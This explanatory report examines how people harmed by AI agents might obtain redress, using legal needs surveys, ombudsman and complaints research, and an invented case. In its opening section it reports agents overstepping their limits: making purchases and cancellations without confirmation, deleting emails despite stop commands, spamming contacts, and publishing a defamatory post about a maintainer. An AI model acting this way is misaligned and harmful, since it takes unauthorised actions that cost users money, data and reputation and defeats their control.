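# Redress for people harmed by AI agents: complaint routes, ombudsmen and what legal needs research implies

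## What is redress, and how can an AI agent harm an ordinary person?

Redress means putting a harm right. An organisation can pay compensation, correct a false record, apologise, reverse a decision or change the practice that caused the harm. These forms are poor substitutes for one another. A jobseeker wrongly rejected by a computer may want a person to review the application far more than they want money, and a refund does little for someone whose medical details have already reached a stranger. Human rights lawyers also include rehabilitation, such as medical care, and guarantees that the harm will not happen again.

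Redress comes after harm has occurred. Much of the law on artificial intelligence applies earlier, requiring companies to assess risks, run tests and prepare documents before a system reaches the public. Some harms occur despite these checks, and the people who suffer them need a way to seek redress.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, applying, booking or screening, with little step-by-step direction. In *Custobots and consumer law*, Malloch and Rust (2026) write that a chatbot responds, while an agent pursues a goal and acts on what it finds, under limited human oversight. An agent may therefore act on a mistake before the user can spot it. If a chatbot recommends the wrong flight, the user can still notice before paying, but an agent may already have paid.

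An agent usually has a developer, which builds the model or the agent itself, and a deployer, the company or public body that uses it with customers, workers or citizens. One company can be both, but a shop that wants a customer service agent will often buy one from another company. The shop is still responsible for the agent under British consumer law, even if a third party designed it, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, whose position Downes reports in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*.

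Because many people use copies of the same agent, one fault can affect all of them. The result is often diffuse harm, which is spread over many people, often small for each and not clearly within one branch of law. For example, a billing error in a popular agent might cost hundreds of thousands of people the price of a takeaway each, and hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over it.

### Who can make someone pay

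The most direct route is to complain to the firm itself. Its complaints staff can refund a charge or reverse a decision the same day, but the firm is judging its own conduct, and nobody there can force it to provide a remedy. Many ombudsmen will not open a case until the firm has had a chance to resolve the complaint.

An ombudsman is an independent body that investigates complaints free of charge and recommends or orders a remedy. Some can legally require a firm to pay an individual. Others, including many that deal with government departments, can only recommend payment and rely on publicity and political pressure to get it made.

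Regulators supervise an industry or a branch of law on behalf of the public. They investigate, ban practices and impose fines. Downes notes that retailers whose agents break UK consumer protection law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. But a fine normally goes to the state. A customer who lost £30 gets nothing from this unless the regulator can also make the firm compensate people, and only some can.

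A court decides a dispute according to law and can order the loser to pay the winner. Tribunals do similar work for particular kinds of dispute, usually with simpler procedures and lower costs. In a 2024 Canadian case, a passenger named Moffatt took Air Canada to a tribunal after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that the airline was not liable for what it said, but the tribunal member rejected this. Air Canada had to pay back about $483, which was less than the price of the ticket, plus roughly $93 in tribunal fees and $26.80 in interest, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures.

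### Three kinds of harmed person

What a person can do about a harm depends a good deal on how they came into contact with the agent.

Some of the people harmed are the agent's own users. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, tried Operator, an agent that OpenAI had both developed and deployed. According to the AI Incident Database, he told it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator bought a carton, which arrived at his door. The database's entry, *Incident 1028*, lists the bill as $31.43 and notes that OpenAI had promised Operator would ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI accepted that Operator had made a mistake. In a statement included in the NZ Herald's reprint of the column, the company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". "Occasionally" suggests that other users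 had the same problem.

Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects several similar complaints about a newer product, Instinct, an assistant that people reach by text message and connect to their credit card. One user reportedly asked for a flight's cancellation terms, and Instinct cancelled the flight. Another faced a $200 fee over a restaurant booking he had never authorised. These accounts come from the users' own posts, so they are weaker evidence than the Operator case, where the company admitted the fault.

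Users can lose data as well as money. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to an email inbox, and it deleted hundreds of messages. Yue repeatedly told it to stop, without effect, and eventually had to intervene physically, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue explained, in remarks quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the original instruction had included the words "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to make room for more, and the instruction was lost. An ordinary user can hardly expect to be better at preventing such losses than someone whose job is to keep AI systems under control.

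A user at least knows that an agent was at work, and usually has an account with the company that runs it. A customer or worker who faces an agent that a company has chosen is worse off. In the largest documented dispute of this kind, job applicant Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of hiring software, in 2023. Mobley alleges that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination part of the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

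No court has found that the alleged discrimination happened. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge had refused to dismiss claims against the company. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and not to let the applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. A hearing on the class question is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

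Workday's defence is that it develops the software but employers deploy it. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", Bot Mutiny reports. The applicants object to features that compare a CV with a job posting, measure how well an application fits the vacancy, and bring past applicants to a recruiter's attention. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each employer decides whether to switch these features on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. An applicant would struggle to answer that last point alone, because a rejection email seldom identifies who or what made the decision.

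The third kind of harmed person never dealt with the agent's owner. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free and widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human who understands any new contribution. The agent then searched the web for material about Shambaugh and published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, mixing invented details with real ones. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

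At the time, Shambaugh did not know whose agent it was, and thought it more likely than not that no human had told it to write the post. Until someone came forward as its operator, there was no firm to complain to and no account to close. People run many agents of this sort on their own computers with free software, so there may be no deployer in the usual sense, only a private owner who is not monitoring the agent. Shambaugh worried less about human readers, who could look up the facts, than about a future employer's AI system that might find the post while checking an application.

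One agent can harm people in more than one of these positions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported the case of Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who installed OpenClaw and gave it access to a messaging app. By Boyd's account, the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, who had not installed it.

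### Dana, an invented example

None of these cases shows one person with several different losses from the same agent, which is where the present arrangements for redress come under most strain. The following example does, but Dana and the companies in it are invented.

Dana lives in Britain, has a long-term illness and pays £15 a month for a job-search agent. The agent fills in her applications and sends them to employers along with her health history. It also moves her to a £45 plan without asking. One employer's screening agent rejects her because of the illness. The job-search agent then books her a trial shift with a different employer but does not pass on a medical restriction on the work she can do, and she is hurt during the shift.

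Suppose a single fault caused everything the job-search agent did. Like Yue's agent, it loses track of the limits on what it may do in its user's name. Because of this fault, 200,000 customers were each overcharged £30, the difference in price between the two plans for one month, and a few of them were injured. In total, the company has taken £6 million it had no right to.

Parts of this example go beyond what the British market currently offers. Downes writes that fully autonomous shopping agents are not yet readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. The change of plan is probably the most plausible part, since the company already takes a monthly payment from Dana. The company would still be bound by the law when using an agent. According to Malloch and Rust, the CMA's starting point is that consumer law applies whether a human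 makes a decision or leaves it to a bot.

A lawyer would divide Dana's bad month into four.

| What happened | Branch of law | Whose conduct is in question | What could put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers received her health history | Privacy | The job-search company | Deletion by everyone who received it, an apology, perhaps compensation |
| Her plan went from £15 to £45 | Consumer | The job-search company | A £30 refund and a return to the old plan |
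| A screening agent rejected her because of her illness | Employment | The first employer, perhaps also the maker of its agent | A fresh decision by a person, or compensation |
| She was hurt on a trial shift | Safety | The second employer and the job-search company | Compensation for the injury and a change in how the agent books shifts |

Dana would not think of these harms as belonging to four branches of law, and she might not notice some of them. The extra £30 is on her bank statement, but she may not read it. Nothing in the rejection reveals that the employer's software had her health history. She would know she was injured, but she could easily blame bad luck or a careless supervisor and never connect the injury with a booking an app made days earlier.

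Even if Dana did make the connection, she would have to work out which company to blame, and each company may hold only its own part of the record. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt its user had only asked it to find. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each have accurate records, but none of those records links the charge to the task. Dana's case also involves two employers. She would need to learn which bodies deal with privacy, subscriptions, discrimination and workplace injuries, and tell each one much the same story while looking for a job and recovering from an accident. The other 199,999 customers have less reason to try, since most have lost only £30.

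What would Dana have to notice, know and do to get each part put right?

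## How often do people see a problem as a legal one?

Dana would have to notice each loss, work out which person or organisation was responsible and ask them for a remedy. In 1981 three American scholars, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, called these steps naming, blaming and claiming. A dispute begins if the other side refuses the claim.

Pleasence, Balmer and Reimers (2011), in *What Really Drives Advice Seeking Behaviour*, point out that people can hold someone responsible in a causal, moral or legal sense, and that what they do next may depend on which. They cite a study by the Pearson Commission, a British royal commission of the 1970s, of people who had been injured. Those who thought someone else had caused the injury, but not that anyone could be "held responsible" for it, made legal claims no more often than those who thought neither. People who thought someone could be held responsible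 claimed much more often. So Dana could know that the app had booked her trial shift and still not think the law had anything to do with it.

### How a legal needs survey works

Court files and lawyers' records leave out people who never went to a court or a lawyer, so researchers have to survey the public. Legal needs surveys ask the general population about everyday problems with a legal side and what people did about them. The modern kind owes most to Hazel Genn's *Paths to Justice* (1999). Genn studied "justiciable" problems, which raise legal issues whether or not the person sees them as legal or uses any part of the justice system. In face-to-face interviews in England and Wales in 1997, 39% of respondents reported at least one such problem in the previous five and a half years. Hers was not the first such survey, and researchers have carried out more than 250 studies in over 110 countries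 and jurisdictions since 1991, according to a World Justice Project count cited in the *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Technical Report*.

Because of Genn's definition, researchers have to ask about problems without calling them legal. They offer a list of concrete events, such as a landlord keeping a deposit or a garage botching a repair, and call them everyday problems. If they asked, "Have you had a legal problem?", someone who put a rejected insurance claim down to bad luck would answer no, and the researchers would count only the problems that people already regarded as legal. Sandefur (2014), in *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, used the same approach and also shuffled the list for each person so that the order would not distort the totals. Researchers ask separately, later on, whether the person thought of the problem as legal.

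In *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Summary report*, Ames, Gallop and colleagues (2024) used this method to survey 10,324 adults in England and Wales for the UK's Ministry of Justice. Of these, 9,284 answered online and interviewers visited the other 1,040 at home. The researchers asked about 11 categories of problem over the previous 18 months. They took some details of up to four problems per person, then chose one at random to ask about at much greater length. They gave rarer kinds of problem a higher chance of being chosen so that they would have enough of each to analyse.

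Half of the respondents reported at least one problem. The share was 52% among those who took part online but only 30% among those an interviewer visited. The *Technical Report* gives the interviewer's presence and differences between the two samples as likely reasons. The interviews ran from March to August 2023, so the results cannot reflect how people use chatbots for such questions today.

A survey of this kind would also miss some of the harm that AI agents do. People can report only what they have noticed, so a jobseeker who doesn't suspect that screening software unfairly rejected them counts as having no problem. The *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Supplementary Findings Volume* (2024), also by Ames and colleagues, has a list of problems that covers Dana's wrong bill and her accident. But none of the 11 categories covers the misuse of personal data, and the employment questions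 concern treatment at work, not rejected applications.

### What people call their problems

The researchers asked, "When the problem first began, would you have described it as a legal problem?" Only 11% of people with a problem said yes, while 75% said no and one in ten did not know.

The answer varied with the kind of problem. People were most likely to say yes about a home they owned (31%), a relationship breakdown (23%) or an accident (21%). Among people with consumer problems, 82% said no, as did 80% of those with neighbour problems and 79% of those with education problems. Even among people who rated their problem as very serious, only 19% had seen it as legal. The share saying yes was similar for people with a degree (13%) and those without (10%). The gap was wider by age, with 15% of people aged 55 and over saying yes, compared with 6% of those aged 18 to 24.

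Ames and colleagues take this to mean that most people are unclear about what counts as a legal issue. That is possible, but the question was about how people would have described the problem, and someone who knows the law entitles them to a refund may still describe a broken kettle as a nuisance. There is also evidence that people can recognise legal matters when asked. Scopelliti and Estes (2023), in *Legal Education and Empowerment Interventions to Improve Low-SES Consumers' Access to Justice*, gave people on low incomes a short definition of a legal matter and then 20 scenarios, half of them legal. With no further teaching, people correctly identified 85.8% of the legal ones. In ordinary life nobody gives them a definition or asks the question, so they may not think of the problem as a legal one.

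Legal characterisation is researchers' term for a person describing their own problem as legal, rather than as bad luck, bureaucracy or a private matter. *What makes a legal problem* (Balmer, Denvir and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of England and Wales, carried out in 2010 and 2012, people put 47% of their problems down to bad luck. They called 18% bureaucratic, 14% moral, 12% social and 11% legal, and could give a problem more than one label. Bad luck is the hardest of these labels for designers of a complaints system to deal with, because people who blame luck have nobody to complain to.

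Among the 2023 respondents, 47% thought the other side was at fault when the problem began. This rose to 69% for consumer problems but was only 14% for debt problems, where 36% did not know or would not say. People who took no action were more likely not to know who was at fault (23%, compared with 14% of everyone with a problem).

### What people do about them

Most people did try to sort the problem out. Ames and colleagues sorted them by the most formal step they had taken:

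| Most formal step taken | Examples | Share of people with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-help only | Searching the web, asking friends | 50% |
| Legal or professional help | A solicitor, Citizens Advice, the local council | 24% |
| A formal process | A court, an ombudsman, mediation | 12% |
| Nothing | | 8% |

Only 5% went to a court or tribunal. Of those with consumer problems, 70% relied on self-help alone, the highest share of any category.

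Self-help often works. By the time of the interview, people had resolved 47% of the problems, and another 31% were still going on or too recent to judge. In 17% of cases, people had given up with the problem unresolved. Some people give up after one adviser refers them to another, but 24% never sought information, advice or help from anyone.

Problems also cluster, and 52% of the people who had any problem had problems in at least two of the 11 categories. Accidents and relationship breakdowns were the most likely to occur alongside other problems. People who had an accident, for example, were more likely than average to also have employment, money and consumer problems. People with long-term health conditions and single parents were among those most likely to have several problems. Dana has both an illness and an injury, so one would expect her to have several problems.

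Her problems would all have the same cause, though, which seems to be less common. When Ames and colleagues asked people with problems in several categories whether these were connected, 57% said they were separate, 23% thought some were related, and 12% traced them all to the same issue. Many of the 57% were no doubt right, since a noisy neighbour has nothing to do with a faulty car. But the researchers relied on people's own accounts, so they could not have detected a shared cause that those people had missed.

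### Why another survey found 25%

The 11% figure from 2023 is close to the results from 2010 and 2012, but in a 2014–15 survey more than twice as many people saw their problem as legal.

| Survey of England and Wales | How people answered | Had a problem in the past 18 months | Saw it as legal at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and Social Justice Panel Survey, 2010 | Face to face | 33% | 10% |
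| Civil and Social Justice Panel Survey, 2012 | Face to face | 33% | 11% |
| Legal Problem and Resolution Survey, 2014–15 | By telephone | 32% | 25% |
| Legal Problem and Resolution Survey, 2023 | Mostly online | 50% | 11% |

It is hard to say why the shares differ. People may mention only their worst problems on the telephone, which look more legal, and also mention minor ones online. That would fit the last two rows, but it would not explain why the shares were only 10% and 11% in the face-to-face surveys, which found about as many problems as the telephone survey. A real change in public attitudes is no more convincing, because the share would have had to more than double within about three years and then fall again.

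Differences in method are the most likely cause. *Legal problem resolution survey 2014 to 2015 findings* warns against direct comparison with the earlier surveys, because its researchers used the telephone and a different set of problem categories. The questions that came just before could also have prompted people to think of the law. The safest conclusion is that between a tenth and a quarter of people with a justiciable problem see it as legal at the start, with three of the four surveys pointing to the lower end.

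Comparing countries is harder still. *The Public Understanding of Law Survey (PULS) Volume 1* (2023), by Balmer, Pleasence and colleagues, found that 42% of people in the Australian state of Victoria reported a problem over two years. In the Netherlands the figure was 61%, but that was in 2009 and over five years. Gaps of this size can appear within one country. The Legal Services Board's *Online survey of individuals' handling of legal issues in England and Wales* (2023) asked about 34 issues over four years and found a figure of 66%, compared with the ministry's 50%.

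How people respond to the same kind of problem is a better guide to national differences. According to Pleasence and colleagues, people in the United Kingdom and Canada often go to a lawyer after an accident that someone else caused, while people in Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong seldom do. New Zealand has a state scheme that compensates injured people without proof of fault, which would account for some of the difference. Injuries are much the same everywhere, so the rest must come from the services available and what people have learned to expect.

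The newest American evidence comes from an experiment in which Balmer and colleagues gave 1,803 US adults three invented disputes each: one with the tax authorities, one with an employer and one with a relative handling a dead person's estate. They randomly varied who had made the mistake, which side owed the money and how much was at stake, from $500 to $50,000. People then said whether they would see the situation as a legal matter and what they would do. Some of these features made people more likely to see a problem as legal, so the label doesn't depend only on personal outlook. Earlier surveys had already linked larger sums with a greater tendency to see a problem as legal. The smallest sum in the experiment was more than ten times Dana's £30.

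### Does calling a problem legal make people act?

If seeing a problem as legal makes people more likely to seek redress, teaching them to recognise legal problems should bring more of them to the bodies that can help. The 2023 survey may support this. In it, 27% of people who saw their problem as legal from the outset used a formal process, compared with 12% of everyone with a problem.

But serious problems look more legal and give people more reason to act. Of those who rated their problem as very serious, 20% used a formal process, however they described the problem. The type of problem matters too. Relationship breakdown was among the problems most often seen as legal, and it was also the type for which people were most likely to use a formal process (38%), partly because separating couples often need a court or a mediator to settle money and childcare. Memory could also exaggerate the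 link. The researchers asked people how they had first seen the problem, sometimes more than a year later, and someone who had since been to court might well remember it as legal all along.

Balmer and colleagues describe a statistical model of the 2010 and 2012 data that estimated the effect of seeing a problem as legal. Seeing it that way was associated with a rise in the use of lawyers from 7% to 19%, and a fall in the share of people handling the problem alone from 59% to 44%. Use of advice agencies such as Citizens Advice was 5% either way.

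Pleasence and colleagues used hypothetical problems to try to separate more directly how people label a problem from how serious they think it is. They recruited 1,031 people aged 16 to 66 through a British online reward scheme and gave each person 30 short descriptions of problems, such as an employer refusing sick pay. People dragged each problem onto a severity scale from 0 to 550. For the first ten problems, they also ticked any labels that applied (moral, legal, bad luck, private, social or criminal) and said where they would go for help.

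Labelling a problem as legal had a much larger effect than its severity on whether people chose a legal adviser. For a fairly mild problem, with a score of 100, the researchers' model predicted that people would choose a legal adviser 34.3% of the time if they had labelled it legal and 5.0% if they had not. For a severe problem, with a score of 400, the figures were 46.6% and 8.3%. These estimates allow for the type of problem and each person's general preference for certain advisers. As in the real surveys, the label made little difference to whether people chose the broader advice sector.

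This does not prove that the label causes the choice of adviser, because the labels were not assigned at random. Respondents chose an adviser moments after ticking "legal", and may have ticked it because they already had a lawyer in mind. The sample was also younger, more male and better educated than the public. The finding about advice agencies is probably more useful for redress, since it means that a service like Citizens Advice can reach people who have never thought of their problem as legal.

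Scopelliti and Estes randomly assigned 812 people with household incomes below £30,000 to three groups. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, commissioned the experiment. The researchers wrote two online lessons of about five minutes each. One explained what a legal matter is, and the other covered where to find help, including free help, and how to pay for it. The control group answered all the questions before seeing either lesson. The second group had the lesson on legal matters first and the lesson on help only at the end. The third group had both lessons before the questions about taking action.

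The lesson on legal matters raised the share of legal scenarios that people recognised from 85.8% to 89.3%. It also raised the share of non-legal scenarios that they wrongly called legal, from 10.4% to 15.0%. People had become more willing to call a problem legal without getting better at telling legal problems from non-legal ones. Scopelliti and Estes argue that this trade-off is acceptable because a false alarm does less harm than a missed right. That is reasonable for someone who goes on to check, but a complaints body would have to deal with the extra cases outside its powers.

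The lesson on getting help had a larger effect. The researchers described an employer who sacks someone for asking to work flexible hours, and asked people whether they would take legal action or do nothing. Among people who had not yet had the lesson, 62.6% said they would take legal action, compared with 78.2% of those who had. Yet 92.2% of all participants recognised the sacking as a legal matter, with no difference between the groups. Many people who knew the problem was legal would still have done nothing, and learning where to go for help changed some of their minds.

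People were saying what they would do about an invented sacking, minutes after a lesson that encouraged them to seek help, so real behaviour would almost certainly change less. They also had to choose between legal action and doing nothing, when most would probably start by talking to the employer. Even so, the result suggests that a campaign to teach people which problems are legal would achieve little unless it also told them where to take those problems.

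### Is it sensible to do nothing?

Perhaps most people who do little are making the right decision. Balmer and colleagues accept that many justiciable problems do not need a lawyer or a court. Ames and colleagues asked people in 2023 why they had never considered going to court, and found that 35% saw no need, 28% thought the problem too trivial, and only 9% did not know that court was a possibility. If Dana had lost only £30, it would not be worth her spending an evening filling in forms to recover it. About two in five people had expected their problem to sort itself out, and 16% of the problems that had ended did so. The researchers estimate that 81% of consumer problems are over within a year.

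But people can only weigh the expense and effort they know about. Someone who thinks they need a lawyer to get a £30 refund will sensibly give up, but might not if they knew an ombudsman would look at the complaint for free. In the Solicitors Regulation Authority's experiment, people who had read about sources of help worried less about the expense, the length of the process and the difficulty of finding someone suitable.

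People can also learn to give up. Pleasence and colleagues cite Sandefur's 2007 work on "frustrated resignation", in which people who have failed to solve one problem stop trying with later ones of the same kind, even against a different opponent. Some groups face repeated problems more often than others. In the 2023 survey, 10% of people on means-tested benefits had had the same kind of problem more than ten times in 18 months, twice the share among people on no benefits. Leaving a problem alone is also riskier when it does not go away. Ames and colleagues found that 77% of people whose problems had lasted, or looked likely to last, five years or more reported effects such as stress or lost income, compared with 36% for problems of one to three months. Harder problems naturally last longer, so delay cannot explain all of that difference.

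Doing nothing makes most sense for the other customers of Dana's job-search company, who each lost £30. But if they all make that reasonable choice, the company keeps almost all of the £6 million. Doing nothing makes much less sense for Dana's injury and her rejected application, because those losses are large enough to be worth pursuing if she ever learns what caused them.

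## Why do people give up before they reach the body that could help?

People with a complaint drop out at every stage between the firm and an outside body, most of them early.

The fullest count comes from Australia, where every financial firm must have an internal complaints process and belong to an outside scheme for complaints it can't resolve. *The consumer journey through the Internal Dispute Resolution process* (O'Shanassy, Compton-Cook and colleagues, 2018) examines complaints about banks, lenders, insurers, pension funds and financial advisers. The study was carried out for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, which published the results as Report 603.

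The researchers surveyed 1,000 adults to find out how common such complaints were, and interviewed about 60 people at length. In March and April 2018 they ran an online survey of 595 people who had complained in the past year and 699 who had considered it but not gone ahead. For every 1,000 people with a grievance against a financial firm, their percentages work out roughly like this:

| What happened | People |
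|---|---|
| Never made a complaint | 540 |
| Complained, then withdrew | 80 |
| Firm decided in their favour | 250 |
| Firm decided against them | 70 |
| Other conclusions | 60 |

Of the 70 who lost, only about 10 took the matter further, for example to an ombudsman. The figure of 10 is very rough, because fewer than 60 people in the survey had lost. Some people had also contacted an ombudsman while still waiting for the firm. The survey was about the firms' own processes, so it did not count people who reached an ombudsman and then gave up. Like any such survey, it also could not count people who had never noticed a problem.

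British government research from 2014 suggested that just 6% of people complained to a third party, according to *Consumer vulnerability and complaint handling* (Brennan, Sourdin and colleagues, 2017). Many firms put things right themselves, so a low figure isn't necessarily a bad sign.

### Why do more than half never complain?

Australians could give several reasons for not complaining, and the most common was that it would make no difference (47%). Some did not think it was worth their time (38%), did not have the time (22%) or wanted to avoid a confrontation (22%). Others were put off because they did not know how long a complaint would take, how to start one or whether they were in the right (38%).

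Confidence seems to matter too. Of the people who held back, 64% had little or no confidence in their ability to make complaints, compared with 41% of those who went ahead.

Of the people counted as never having complained, 19% had told the firm in person that they were unhappy and 6% had sent it a message on social media. O'Shanassy and colleagues argue that the firms should have treated both as the start of a complaint. Otherwise, a customer may believe that the firm has ignored their complaint when the firm has no record of one. The same could easily happen to Dana if she typed "why have you charged me £45?" into her job-search agent's chat window and got a polite explanation of the new plan.

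### Waiting for the firm

Firms settled 13% of complaints on the day they received them. Most of the other complainants had to wait, and only 26% of those who waited said they received any update. About half of them chased the firm or asked for someone more senior.

Of all complainants, 18% withdrew before the firm reached a conclusion. Only 5% told the firm, and the other 13% simply stopped. When the researchers asked everyone who had withdrawn why, 45% said they had chased the firm and still had no conclusion, 40% had heard nothing for a long time, and 30% had received poor service and realised that carrying on was too difficult. The paperwork deterred 20%. Another 17% realised that their complaint was no longer valid, so not everyone who withdrew lost out. Judging by the report's sample sizes, only about 70 people had withdrawn, so all these percentages are approximate.

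Rohan, one of the people interviewed, gave up a dispute over about A$140. A cash machine in Israel had paid out a quarter of the money he asked for, but his account was charged for all of it. His own bank then recorded the wrong disputed amount, so the Israeli bank kept rejecting the claim. Rohan dealt with eight or nine people between January and April before dropping it. He knew he could go to the ombudsman, but described that as "something I'd prefer not to do until I'm very fed up".

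Staff can also steer people away from complaining. Paul, who was trying to withdraw money from his parents' pension account, said a call centre worker had warned him that they could no longer speak to him if he made a formal complaint. He waited another two to three weeks before complaining, and the firm then dealt with the problem.

### When can an outside body step in?

The time a firm has before an ombudsman will step in varies by country and product. In Britain, a financial firm usually has eight weeks to send its final response. The customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service once that response arrives or the eight weeks run out. At the time of the ASIC research, Australian firms had 45 days, or 90 for pension complaints. The regulator has since cut the standard limit to 30 days.

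There is a good case for some delay before an ombudsman accepts a complaint. In the Australian survey, 47% of complaints were over within a week and 81% within the legal time limit. An ombudsman who accepted every complaint on the first day would spend much of their time on cases that firms were about to settle.

But a waiting period only works if people know when it has ended and where to go next. Australian firms that missed the deadline had to explain the outside scheme to the customer, but only 21% of affected customers said the firm had done so. Some of the others may have forgotten the explanation or never read the letter, but even then it had not served its purpose.

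People can also contact the right body too early. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, had YouGov survey people who had done this and had to go back to the lawyer they were unhappy with. Nearly half had looked for guidance on the ombudsman's website before getting in touch. When asked what the website had told them to do, 68% said to complain to the law firm, but 53% said to contact the ombudsman.

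### Finding the right body

Lawyers and officials use the term alternative dispute resolution (ADR) for routes outside court, including ombudsmen, mediation, conciliation and arbitration. Few members of the public use the term. *Consumer awareness of Alternative Dispute Resolution services* (2026), from the consumer group Which?, reports a June poll of 2,099 UK adults by the research company Yonder. In the poll, 61% said they had heard of a process or service that could help resolve a complaint without going to court. When asked for examples, a third of this group could not think of any. Nearly a fifth mentioned an ombudsman, and the next most common answer was Citizens Advice, which advises people but does not decide disputes. Hardly anyone named mediation, arbitration or ADR.

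Awareness looked much higher when people saw a list. About nine in ten recognised "ombudsman", 85% "mediation" and 64% "adjudication", which nobody had named unprompted. Some probably only recognised an ordinary English word. A better sign of knowledge is that 59% said they knew something about what an ombudsman does, and 22% of those described it, without help, as independent, impartial or neutral.

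The idea of an ombudsman is familiar enough, but someone who understands it may still not know which ombudsman deals with a job-search app, or whether any does.

The number of schemes makes this harder. Gill, Creutzfeldt and colleagues, in *Confusion, gaps, and overlaps*, counted 147 ADR schemes in the UK in research for Citizens Advice, completed in 2017. The Office of Fair Trading had found 95 in 2010. The researchers attribute the growth mainly to a European directive that took effect in 2015. Under the British rules that followed, a firm that could not settle a complaint had to point the customer to an approved scheme and say whether it would use it. Outside the sectors where ADR was compulsory, the firm could refuse, so a customer might receive a letter that named a scheme and said the firm would not use it.

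In some sectors several schemes competed and the firm chose which one to join, so two people with the same complaint about different firms might have to go to different bodies with different procedures. Even a single organisation could be confusing. The travel association ABTA ran separate conciliation, arbitration and mediation schemes for holidaymakers. Gill and colleagues accept that competition can raise standards, but argue that consumers shouldn't have to deal with it. They recommend one provider in each regulated sector, with regular tenders for the contract. Competition also gives schemes a reason not to annoy the firms they depend on to sign up.

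Gill and colleagues make a convincing case that the system was confusing, but they did not measure how many people gave up because of the confusion. They interviewed 37 people who had used a scheme, and so had not given up before reaching one. They also commissioned a poll of 2,109 members of the public, only 34 of whom had ever used a scheme.

The people who reach these bodies may not be typical of those who need them. Brennan and colleagues cite a study of 14 schemes in the UK, Germany and France whose users were mostly male, over 50 and well educated. But they also cite research for Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, which found few differences between customers who took a complaint to the ombudsman and those who did not.

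### Sent from one adviser to the next

Many people first ask an adviser for help and are sent to someone else, and some never get there. Researchers call this referral fatigue, and Pascoe Pleasence and colleagues measured it in 2004. *A trouble shared* (Moorhead and Robinson, 2006) summarises their finding that people became less likely to turn up at the next place each time an adviser sent them on. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether a second referral loses a few people or most of them. The OECD's *People centred justice pathways and services* states that referral fatigue contributes to "many people abandoning justice pathways at an early stage".

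Moorhead and Robinson's team sat in on 178 interviews at 12 solicitors' firms and advice agencies in London, South Wales and south-west England. They also asked advisers about 487 other cases and interviewed 58 clients. Between 40% and 50% of clients had problems in more than one specialist area, so one adviser often could not deal with everything.

The researchers distinguished between referral, where the adviser books an appointment with a named person, and signposting, where the adviser only tells the client to try someone else. Advisers without a specialism sent clients on in 28% of problems, about half the time by signposting. Specialists sent clients on in only 13% of problems outside their field, perhaps because they doubted that anyone else had room. Most referrals were to colleagues in the same organisation. Clients who needed a different organisation usually had to contact it themselves,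 and many were ill, in debt or caring for someone.

Many advisers did not know what happened to clients after signposting them elsewhere. "I've no idea how effective it is," one solicitor said. Another thought a client could try ten providers without finding one who could deal with the problem. If nobody checks whether the client reached the next adviser, the first can count the case as finished and the second never hears of it. Half of the 58 clients had further problems that the interview had not dealt with.

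### Is fragmentation to blame?

The evidence that people give up because there are too many bodies, and that merging them would solve the problem, is weaker than it looks.

Most people who give up do so before the firm has reached a conclusion. About 620 of the 1,000 Australians in the table did, and few of them are likely to have dealt with an outside body. Merging two ombudsmen will not change the mind of someone who thinks it pointless to complain to their own bank. Knowing that a powerful ombudsman could overrule the bank might, but O'Shanassy and colleagues did not test this.

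Their research partly tested whether passing people between staff makes them give up. In the interviews, some people said it had made them question whether to continue. But in the survey, the number of staff people had dealt with was unrelated to whether they withdrew. The survey could have missed a real effect, because someone who gives up after a week has had little time to meet many staff, and about 70 withdrawals are too few to detect a modest effect. The result also may not apply to people sent from one organisation to another, since starting again with a new organisation is harder than dealing with a fifth person at the same bank.

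Referral fatigue is better evidence because it concerns moves between advisers, but it is still only an association. People whom several advisers have sent elsewhere tend to have problems that are difficult or that nobody has the power to fix, and some will sensibly conclude that there is no remedy. To test whether the referrals themselves make people give up, researchers would have to take similar people, give half of them a phone number and the other half a booked appointment, and count how many in each group arrived. Trials of this kind are rare in legal help, and some have never started. Policy in Practice's *Exploring the potential of administrative benefits data to evaluate the impact* (2026) explains that advisers object to choosing at random who gets help, many participants drop out, and samples are often too small.

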